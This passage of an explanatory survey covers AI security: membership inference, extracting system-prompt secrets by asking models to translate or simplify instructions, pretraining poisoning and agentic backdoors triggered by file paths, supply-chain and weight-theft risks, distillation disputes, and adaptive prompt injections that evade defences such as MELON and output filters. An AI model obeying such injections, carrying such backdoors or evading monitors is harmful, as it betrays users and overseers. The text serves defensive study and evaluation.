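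Removing duplicates creates another difference between training texts and unseen texts. Developers often remove duplicates from the training set before training. A researcher who later removes unseen texts that overlap with the training set still leaves duplicates among the unseen texts, and a word-counting classifier can detect this difference. The unclear boundary between training data and other web text, described earlier, adds to the problem.

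Wang and colleagues avoid these problems by testing a Pythia model saved partway through training. Pythia is a family of open models whose developers shuffled the training data, so the text just before and just after a given point differs only in whether the model has seen it. The word-based classifiers Wang and colleagues used could no longer tell the two groups apart, and neither could six published attacks. A standard score for such attacks is the chance that the attack rates a random training passage as more likely to be training data than a random unseen one, so guessing scores 50%. The six attacks scored between 48.7% and 51.3%, and none was significantly better than guessing.

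Membership may still be discoverable despite these results. The Pythia models in the test had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues mention a stronger attack that does succeed but requires training many comparison models, which is very expensive. Averages can also hide a few badly exposed records, as they did with GPT-2. The results do show that older claims of success need rechecking. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compares 15 attacks on larger open models and includes a version with deliberately mismatched sets to show how much the mismatch affects the results.

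*Stop using Conventional Metrics to Evaluate Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs* (2026) recommends drawing the training passages and the controls from the same period. The Wikipedia comparison by Cooper and colleagues doesn't quite meet this standard, because its training passages date from 2021 to 2023 and its controls from 2024. That gap is much smaller than in the older benchmark. But if articles about new events are harder to predict, the controls score too low, and the true share of false positives is somewhat higher than 24%.

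### Secrets in the system prompt

Text in the context is much easier to extract than text in the weights, because the model receives an exact copy of it as input. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) tested extraction from the context on 363 models available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. The researchers put a random 16-character code in each model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the code by sending messages as an ordinary user.

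The agent obtained the code from 296 of the 363 models, or 82%. It failed with 50, and the other 17 were unsuitable for the test, for example because they handled only audio. Most of the successful requests were simple. Asking the model to translate its instructions into French worked on 116 models, and asking for a version in simpler English worked on another 67.

The 50 that did not leak the code include many of the newest leading models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.7. Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5 leaked it. This suggests that newer models protect their instructions better, but the study can't show how much better. It counted a single leak in any number of attempts as a success for the agent, so the results don't include leak rates. The models that did not leak the code might still do so in response to requests the agent didn't try. The researchers also counted only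 exact copies of the code, so they may have missed partial or encoded leaks.

The code also had no stated purpose. A model might be less likely to reveal something labelled as a password, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues make no claim about that.

Claude Opus 4.6 also revealed its code, although the assistant built on it kept a secret through about 6,000 emails in the public challenge described earlier. The two tests differed in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that the attackers in the challenge wrote emails, which should have no authority, while the agent wrote as the user. A model that resists strangers' emails may still reveal a company's system prompt to the company's own customers.

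The harm from a leaked system prompt depends on what the prompt contains. A competitor would gain little from reading the email assistant's instructions on tone, but a database password in the same prompt could expose every customer's data. OWASP advises developers not to treat the system prompt as secret or rely on it for security.

### What can defences do?

Developers can remove repeated text before training, since repetition encourages memorization. Carlini and colleagues recommend this but note that it can't prevent every leak. GPT-2's developers had already removed duplicate documents, but a string can still appear many times within one page. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the larger Pythia model produced more memorized text when trained on deduplicated data (0.596% of its output) than when trained on the original data (0.548%). One possible reason is that the deduplicated dataset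 was smaller, so training went through part of it a second time.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. The developer limits how much any one record can influence each step of training and adds random noise. Let A be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. For every set S of possible resulting models, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

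Here ε is a privacy limit, unrelated to the bound on changes to images, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee covers membership inference as well as extraction. With δ = 0, an attacker who starts with even odds that a record was in the training data can become at most 73% sure that it was if ε = 1, and at most 99.97% sure if ε = 8. The phrase "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of ε.

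The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each email is one record with ε = 0.1, a phone number in the signature of 50 emails has an effective ε of 5, and the attacker may become 99% sure. Treating all of one customer's mail as a single record solves the problem of repetition within that customer's messages, but other people's messages may contain the number too. Carlini and colleagues add that differentially private training takes longer and usually makes the model less accurate, especially on rare material. These drawbacks may be acceptable for a small model fine-tuned on customers' mail. The training does not protect data that the software later puts in the model's context.

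Output filters check the reply before the user sees it. In the book study, Google's filter against reciting copyrighted text interrupted Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the researchers got past it by changing the request and the model's settings. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, asking for shorter replies was enough to avoid refusals. Someone also has to specify what a filter should look for. A company can supply a list of books or passwords, but nobody has a list of every private fact in a web-scale dataset.

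A filter is more useful for a single known secret. Searching each reply for the 16-character code would have blocked all 296 leaks, because the researchers counted only exact copies as leaks. Attackers could then have asked for the code backwards, as in the hidden-key task, and the study doesn't show how many models would have produced it.

Keeping the secret out of the context is more reliable. The email assistant's model doesn't need the mail server's password to send mail. It can output a request to send a message, and ordinary software can add the password afterwards. No prompt can then extract the password from the model, although an attacker may still get the model to misuse the email tool.

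This doesn't work for the user's own emails, which the assistant has to read to answer them. The company can include only the thread the task requires in the context. Some tasks, such as finding every contract that expires this year, still need most of the mailbox, and for those the remaining protection is to control what the assistant can send and to whom.

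## How can the model itself be corrupted, copied or stolen?

The company behind the email assistant can keep passwords out of the model's context, but it still has to trust the model. It probably didn't train the model itself, and nobody can tell how the assistant will behave by reading several billion weights. An attacker can damage the model's integrity by altering the weights, or its confidentiality by copying them. Copying mainly hurts the developer until the thief uses the copy against other people.

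### How many poisoned documents does it take?

An attacker can poison a language model by publishing text on the open web and waiting for a developer to collect it, whereas poisoning a classifier usually requires getting examples into a fixed, labelled dataset. However, the attacker has less control this way, because a filter may discard the text and later training may erase its effect.

Researchers used to measure the attacker's contribution as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. This made large models seem fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of poisoned documents. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters,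 usually on about 20 tokens per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. The 72 models included repeats and some variation in the amount of clean text.

Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The aim was to create a backdoor, a change in behaviour that appears only with a trigger. Here, the model was meant to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

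The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000. The smallest model normally trained on 12 billion tokens and the largest on 260 billion, so the poisoned shares were

420,000 / 12 billion = 0.0035% and 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%.

If the attack needed a fixed share of the training data, an attacker who succeeded with 250 documents against the smallest model would need about 5,400 against the largest. The table compares the fixed count with the older assumption of 0.1% of the training data. The last row is calculated rather than measured, for a training set of a size large developers now use.

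| Training set | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | About 7,100 |
| 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | About 155,000 |
| 15 trillion tokens | 0.0000028% | About 8.9 million |

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with two other behaviours. One backdoor made a partly trained model switch from English to German. The other, planted during fine-tuning, made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean fine-tuning data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

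However, gibberish is easy to teach. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data. More training on clean text also weakened the German backdoor, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pre-training survives safety training.

### From a web comment to a working agent

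Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how an outsider could get the documents into a training set. They considered an attacker who posts comments on other people's websites. In a sample of 181,857 pages from a public web archive, 3.4% had comments. The researchers put poisoned comments into saved copies of such pages and processed them with the tools used for an open training set. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of those then survived the filters. The chance that a comment aimed at a random page reaches the training data is therefore

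0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.13%.

At that rate, an attacker needs about 190,000 attempts to place 250 comments. An attacker who tries only pages that accept comments needs about 6,300, provided the sites don't block automated posting.

Those 250 comments would probably have less effect than the 250 documents in the other study, because they averaged 38 words, far less than 1,680 tokens. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training. In a test by Graf and colleagues, this removed gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of planted claims, such as that one car brand is better than another.

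Planted claims also have to survive later training. Graf and colleagues trained models on comments that favoured one brand over a rival. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preference for that brand rose by 19 percentage points when these comments made up 0.1% of the training data. Fine-tuning on clean data cut the increase to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the effect.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison looked like ordinary technical writing, such as notes on software changes, and stated as fact that a certain trigger calls for a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website.

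One trigger was any file path containing the word "anthropic". Such a path could easily occur on a computer at that company, so the attacker would not have to plant anything. After all the clean training, this backdoor worked on 13.1% of test prompts in the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% with 1.7 billion and 92.7% with 4 billion. These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts produces the command, so a model that produced it on only about 8% of single attempts could still score 92.7%. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant, the backdoor in the largest model worked on 10.5% of prompts.

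The trends probably run in opposite directions because clean fine-tuning includes many ordinary questions and answers, which can correct a general bias, but few or no examples of the trigger. The studies also used different models and measures, so this explanation needs a direct test.

It is also unclear whether a small fixed number of documents is enough to cause harmful actions. When Hu and colleagues reduced the number of poisoned documents to 2,500, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the rare trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. They expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but their largest model was much smaller than a commercial one.

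### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

Suppose a share π of the test inputs contains the trigger. The measured accuracy of a backdoored model is

A = (1 − π) × A₀ + π × A₁,

where A₀ is its accuracy without the trigger and A₁ its accuracy with it. If the testers don't know the trigger, π is usually zero and A₁ has no effect on the score. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. On a separate set of ordinary command-line requests, the poisoned agents never produced the malicious command.

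Testers can't search for the trigger by brute force either, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers. A trigger made of ordinary text is easier to find in one way, because a company that tests an agent on its own files may come across it by accident. But the company can't remove such a trigger from the agent's input without also removing the file paths that the agent needs.

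Hu and colleagues therefore recommend checking what an agent is about to do, since the attack must eventually produce a command. A runtime monitor, which performs this check, works well against a download from an unknown site but would be much less useful against a backdoor that made a coding agent write subtly insecure software.

### Attacks on the supply chain

Poisoning web pages is an unreliable way to change a model, but a dishonest supplier can alter the finished weights directly and test the backdoor before publishing the file. A company that downloads the file can compare its checksum (a short code calculated from its contents) with the published one. A match shows that nobody changed the file in transit, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the supplier added before publication.

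A model file can also carry code that attacks the computer that loads it. Many developers have distributed models in Python's pickle format, which can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. The safetensors format avoids this because it stores only numbers and descriptions of them. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files contained malicious code that would have given an attacker remote control of the user's computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the files, which were packed in an unusual way and partly broken. The code still ran because it came before the broken part. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than an attack campaign.

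A model file in a safe format can still contain unsafe weights. The same is true of adapters, which are small files of extra weights that change how a larger model behaves. A company may examine a model carefully and then introduce a backdoor by adding an adapter from an unknown author. Fine-tuning datasets carry a similar risk, and experiments by Souly and colleagues suggest that mixing in more clean data is a poor defence.

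Attackers can also compromise the software around the model. In early 2026, a tampered release of the coding assistant Cline reached users as an ordinary update, and examining the model's weights would not have revealed it.

A company that rents a model can't be sure which model is answering. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses the Chinese developer Moonshot of secretly forwarding almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, while the customers believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi. Anthropic says some requests contained working passwords. If the email assistant ran on such a service, its users' mail would go to a company that the threat model doesn't include. Anthropic also says Moonshot saved at least some of Claude's answers to train its own models, so the requests that exposed customers' data also helped to copy Claude.

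### Three ways to take a model

| Method | Access the thief needs | What the thief gets | The developer's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters through queries | An account that returns detailed token probabilities | A small part of the model | Still in force |
| Distillation | Very many of the model's answers | A different model with some of the same abilities | The thief decides whether to rebuild them |
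| Stealing the weight files | Entry to a system that stores the weights, or help from someone who has it | The model itself | Outside filters are gone, and the thief can train refusals away |

**Recovering parameters.** In its last step, a language model multiplies a list of d internal numbers, h, by a matrix of weights, W, to get a score for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary:

z = W × h.

Every list of V scores is a combination of the same d columns of W, where V may be 100,000 and d only a few thousand. An attacker who collects more than d lists can find d by counting how many are linearly independent, and can then calculate W, apart from an unknown d × d matrix that mixes its columns.

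In 2024 a team led by Nicholas Carlini extracted the parameters of the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. The team reconstructed the models' raw token scores using the token probabilities that the service returned and a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more likely. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to make the attack harder. The attack needs only an ordinary account, but it can't recover the earlier layers, so the attacker learns something about the model's design without obtaining a working copy.

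**Distillation.** A developer can train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". If the teacher answers prompt x with the text y, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −log P(y | x),

where P(y | x) is the chance that the student would generate the whole answer. This is ordinary fine-tuning with another model's answers as the examples. Developers routinely use it to make cheaper versions of their own models, and the student does not need to have the same architecture as the teacher.

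The dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google and OpenAI made similar accusations that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and says the companies got around this by using resellers with large networks of accounts.

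Its September report names seven Chinese companies and gives much larger figures for some of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

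The report also accuses SenseTime of buying transcripts from data vendors, and MiniMax of setting up a reseller through a shell company to collect them. Much of the activity targeted Claude's written reasoning, which shows a student model how to reach an answer. Anthropic normally returns only a coded reference to the full reasoning, but it says Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references and got Claude to turn them back into text in a new session.

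In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI supported the accusations. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' strategy and says the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

China rejects the US accusations. A foreign ministry spokesperson said that Chinese AI came from the country's own technological strength, and ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately comment. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that US companies also use.

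Moonshot had already denied the claim about its Kimi K3 model in July. *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026), an article for a Chinese business newspaper, reports that Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's business with corporate customers, credited K3's performance to an original architecture. It adds that even Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes another Moonshot employee, who joked that distilling Claude Fable and launching K3 within 15 days of Fable's release would be a world record. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence.

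The 15-day argument is a good one against K3 being mainly a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out a last round of fine-tuning on Fable's answers or earlier use of other Claude models. The US advisory says Moonshot used Fable data for K3. But Anthropic's report says Moonshot's traffic went mostly to its Opus models, and that only one distillation case, apparently Zhipu's, involved Fable or the related Mythos models. Some of the advisory's dates are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025.

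Anthropic can count requests to its own service, so its evidence of large-scale collection is fairly strong, though outsiders can't check the records. It knows much less about what happened in other companies' training runs. The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much of a rival's performance came from Claude, and both Anthropic and the US government have an interest in a high estimate. The commerce ministry is right that the technique is common, but that doesn't address the accusations about false identities and stolen payment cards.

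Anthropic says a distilled model does not inherit its safeguards. This is plausible, because some safeguards are separate filters that distillation does not copy, and a company can leave refusals out of the training data. The earlier experiments, in which training on harmless answers improved open models on dangerous tasks, also support the claim. Safeguards on the teacher can still limit what a student learns. Anthropic says Zhipu gave up on copying Fable's hacking skills because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another US company's model.

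Defenders look for patterns across accounts, since a single request usually looks innocent. The US agencies also suggest subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. A wrongly suspected customer would then get worse answers without being told, which is a serious drawback for anyone who builds a product on the model.

**Stealing the weight files.** A thief who has the weights can run the model itself rather than an imitation. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, notes that this requires only the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power. RAND put the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The developer can't monitor how the stolen copy is used, close an account or correct a mistake.

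RAND counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model by 2024, and perhaps two. It cites Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Both leaks appear to have come through people with authorised access, so a threat model that considers only outside hackers would have missed them.

The size of the weight files helps the defender because large files take longer to copy. A thief could copy one terabyte of weights in about 28 hours at 10 megabytes per second, but would need more than three years if the only connection out of the building carried 10 kilobytes per second. RAND also recommends interfaces that let staff use the weights without being able to copy them, because most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole file.

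Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* reports that the RAND study identifies 38 methods of attack and defines five levels of security. *Security*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes the first level as enough against amateurs, the third as aimed at criminal groups or insiders, and the fifth as meant for an organisation that a state treats as a priority target. RAND estimated which attackers could carry out which attacks by averaging expert opinions from interviews with 32 people, who sometimes disagreed strongly.

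Protecting the files does not protect the knowledge used to create them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same approach to training methods and lists 44 ways to attack them. An engineer can reveal some training methods in a short conversation, and limiting network traffic will not prevent that.

Whether the email assistant's weights need to be secret depends on which weights the company uses. If the company runs a published model, anyone can download the same weights, so it only has to prevent tampering with its own copy. If it has fine-tuned the model on customers' mail, a thief who copies the new weights may be able to extract some of that mail without access to any mailbox.

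## How is security measured when accuracy no longer measures it?

Suppose two vendors offer the company behind the email assistant a filter against prompt injection. The first reports that 1% of attacks got through in its tests, and the second reports 5%. The second filter may still be better, because the first vendor may have tried a few hundred old attacks once each, while the second may have paid experts to spend a week looking for new ones.

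Both vendors are quoting an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of attacked tasks, in which the attacker achieves their goal. In robust accuracy tests for classifiers, the bound ε limited what the attacker could do, and the label determined what counted as an error. An attack success rate for an assistant has neither, so it means little unless the tester also states who the attacker was, what they knew, how many attempts they had, which tasks they attacked, and who or what decided that an attempt had worked.

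### How many attempts, and by which attacker?

As with the injected email sent to 100 users, repeated attempts raise an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Emails cost almost nothing to send, so the company should care more about the 63% than the 1%.

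This calculation assumes that all tasks are equally easy to attack. Suppose the attack always succeeds on one task in a hundred and never on the other 99. The average success rate for a single attempt is still 1%, but after 100 attempts on each task the attacker has broken only 1% of them. A 1% average can therefore mean that the attacker breaks anywhere from 1% to 63% of tasks after 100 attempts on each, or more if the attacker learns from failures.

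Real results fall between these extremes. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. The same calculation would have predicted 38% within 10 attempts and 99% within 100. Some targets evidently resisted much better than the average suggests, so the success rate within 100 attempts could not have been calculated from the first-attempt rate alone.

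Two attacks with nearly the same average success rate can also differ in how many tasks they break. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, used AgentDojo to attack an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5, testing 80 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One language model wrote injections and revised the most promising ones after another model scored the agent's responses. Injections tailored to one pair succeeded in 4.5% of runs, and general ones meant to work on any task in 4.7%. But over four separate searches, with six runs of each resulting injection, the tailored ones broke about 14% of the pairs at least once and the general ones broke 30%.

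The success rate also depends heavily on the attacker's ability. When the smaller GPT-5-mini wrote the general injections, they succeeded in 0.4% of runs, so a tester who used it would have thought GPT-5 about 12 times safer. Some attacking models refused to help, or wrote injections that included warnings not to trust the injected text, so testing with a safety-trained attacker can understate how vulnerable the target is.

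The choice of tasks matters just as much. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the tailored injections succeeded about 67% of the time on workplace chat tasks, but much less often on email and calendar tasks. The general injections never worked against GPT-5 on travel-booking tasks, which Hofer and colleagues had not used to develop them.

### Who decides that an attack worked?

Testers often have a language model judge the results, because people can't read thousands of transcripts. If t is the true success rate, s is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f is the share of failures that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

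r = s × t + f × (1 − t).

Suppose the true rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. The tester reports

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 6.7%,

more than three times the true rate. Nearly three-quarters of the reported successes are failures. If a new defence then cuts the true rate tenfold, to 0.2%, the reported rate falls only to 5.2%, and the defence looks almost useless.

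A tester who knows s and f can solve the equation for t, but when successful attacks are rare, a small error in f causes a large relative error in t. If the judge actually flags 6% of failures, the same 6.7% implies a true rate of 0.8%.

The judge that Hofer and colleagues used flagged every attack that succeeded, but only 52% of the attacks it flagged against Qwen3-4B had worked, and only 29% of those it flagged against GPT-5. Its overall accuracy was still higher on GPT-5 (86%, compared with 53%), because most attacks on GPT-5 failed and the judge usually labelled those failures correctly. The researchers used the judge only to guide the search. The published rates came from a program that checked whether the agent had sent the email or moved the money.

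Such a check is impossible when the harm lies in the text itself, so the problem of defining harm returns. Rando and colleagues point out that many judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless. Non-experts also struggle to tell whether bomb-making instructions would work.

An evaluation can also overrate a defence that filters answers with a model similar to the judge. The filter blocks the answers that the judge would have flagged, and the judge also misses most of the harmful answers that remain. The defence can then get a nearly perfect score without being effective.

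### Attackers who know the defence

Fixed lists of known attacks are a poor test, because real attackers can change their approach when it fails. An adaptive attack is designed or revised with knowledge of the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Three added wording to the prompt, three trained the model on examples of attacks, four put a separate filter around the model, and two relied on a hidden test that the attacker supposedly wouldn't know about.

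All the attacks followed the same loop of proposing a text, scoring the response, keeping the best candidates and revising them. The researchers used gradients, reinforcement learning that trained the attacking model on its own results, and a search of up to 800 queries in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts. They also held a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, they picked the methods they thought most likely to work.

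Two of the prompt-based defences try to keep the model focused on the user's task. Spotlighting uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks but rose above 95% with the search attack. One successful injection described the attacker's actions as a prerequisite for the user's task, so reminding the model of that task did not help.

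The detailed results are more mixed. The table compares an undefended agent with seven defences on two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed (Gemini) | Fixed attack succeeds (Gemini) | Search attack succeeds (Gemini) | Search attack succeeds (GPT-5 Mini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
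| Prompt sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI filter | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard filter | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard filter | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor filter | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON hidden test | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

The 1% figure came from combining spotlighting with a model already trained to resist injections. With Gemini, the fixed attack got past spotlighting 28% of the time. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so a tester who used only that attack would have given every GPT-5 Mini row a perfect score. Spotlighting also seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini somewhat, but results varied a lot between runs of the search.

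The attack on MELON shows how much an attacker can gain from knowing how a defence works. MELON runs the agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON flags the call as the result of an injection. An attacker who knew this added a note telling any system summarising the text to ignore the instructions in it. The agent then made the malicious call only in the first run, so MELON did not detect it. With Llama 3.3 70B, this raised the attack's success rate from 76% to 95%.

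A score can also mislead an automated attacker. In one experiment, the attacking model learned to repeat a target phrase many times, which made the target model more likely to echo it. This earned a high score but revealed almost nothing about the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked the successful attacks by hand.

### People against automated search

The competition and the search attack overlapped in 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search attack succeeded in 69% of them. But many people could try each scenario, and the search had only one run at each. Of the three people who tried all 29, one did better than the search, at 75%, and the other two did worse. The result is good evidence that a test should include people, but not that a typical human attacker beats a machine.

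Attack success rates can vary widely within the same competition. In one challenge against GPT-5 Mini with prompt sandwiching, about 0.2% of submissions worked, but the challenge still counts as broken. In another, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against a Gemini model with the PromptGuard filter, compared with 9.3% without it. The filter probably did not help the attackers. Participants weren't told whether a defence was present, and they may have differed in skill or effort.

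Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because the attacks would have been bound to fail in most of their scenarios. Their results are therefore strong evidence against relying on prompts, training and filters alone, but don't show that every defence fails.

### Attacks on agents that look at web pages

In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to agents that see web pages as images. They added innocent-looking pop-ups, with text such as "Your session has expired," to copies of ten websites. The pop-up's button led to a fake sign-in page, a permission request or a download, but the link's address did not appear on the screen. One type of agent saw only screenshots, and the other also received a list of the page's buttons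 and links.

An attacker who knew how the defence worked could revise each pop-up in up to ten rounds. The final attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both types of agent. The original pop-ups had already succeeded 89% to 92% of the time against undefended agents, which ran on a fairly small model. Most of the defences had barely reduced that rate, so revising the pop-ups could raise it only slightly.

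Adaptation mattered most against SnapGuard, a detector that examines screenshots. On agents that also received the list of page elements, adaptation raised the attack success rate from 15.9% to 80.6%. SnapGuard's good initial result was partly accidental, because nearly all its alarms came from a check of the image's visual complexity, which plain borders in the screenshots often set off.

Zhang and colleagues also measured whether the agent reached the attacker's page, interacted with it, and did what the attacker wanted. Measuring these stages separately helps in choosing a defence, because an agent that often reaches a fake sign-in page but never types a password needs a different remedy from one that types one every time.

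### What does a defence cost?

Retraining another detector on the attack pages cut the success rate of the original attacks to zero. But the retrained detector raised false alarms on up to 76.7% of pages with harmless pop-ups, compared with 1.1% before. The test also used fixed pages, so it doesn't show how the detector would perform against an attacker who had studied it.

Usefulness is harder to measure than a classifier's accuracy on a test set because people use an assistant for so many things. AgentDojo partly measures it by counting completed tasks. The PIGuard filter had the lowest attack success rate with Gemini, but it cut the share of completed tasks from 74% to 39%. A company that looked only at attack success rates would choose a filter that makes its product fail on most tasks.

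Even the completed tasks may not resemble a particular customer's work, so the company can replay a sample of ordinary requests, with permission, and compare the results with and without the defence. It should set every filter to the same false alarm rate before comparing attack success rates, because almost any filter blocks more attacks if it is allowed to block more harmless messages.

### Developers' own figures

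AI developers now publish the results of prompt injection tests, often in a "system card" that accompanies a new model. The table shows results for four of Anthropic's models, in order of release. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reported the February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
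| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, no added safeguards | Rate per attempt | 31.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | Browser, with safeguards | Rate per attempt | 0.5% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | 0% |

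Opus 4.6 scores 0% or 78.6% depending on where the attack arrives. The figures for Opus 4.8 come from a later VentureBeat article, which adds that the attacker was adaptive. Those figures show how much protection can come from outside the model. A customer who uses the model through a different product may not have those safeguards.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the last two rows. The drop in Gray Swan's test from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% is a real improvement, since both were measured with the same number of attempts. The 0% is less conclusive, for the same reasons as the 720 failed attempts on auto mode. Even if the 129 scenarios were typical of real attacks, the true rate could be about 2.3%.

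OpenAI reported a robustness score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5, where higher is better, based on attacks OpenAI already knew. That score is not meaningfully comparable with Anthropic's results. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that the later GPT-5.6 had low failure rates for attacks that came directly through chat and higher ones for attacks that came through tools and outside content. Most attacks on an email assistant are of the second kind.

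A published figure can also go out of date without anyone noticing. Developers often update closed models and the filters around them without announcing it, and they may block an attack soon after someone publishes it. Rando and colleagues conclude that these changes make it nearly impossible to reproduce results or compare methods properly. If a published attack stops working, outsiders can't tell whether the developer fixed the underlying weakness or just blocked that wording. The company behind the email assistant can at least record the model version and date of each test, repeat the test on a schedule, and include newly written attacks every time.

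### What benchmarks leave out

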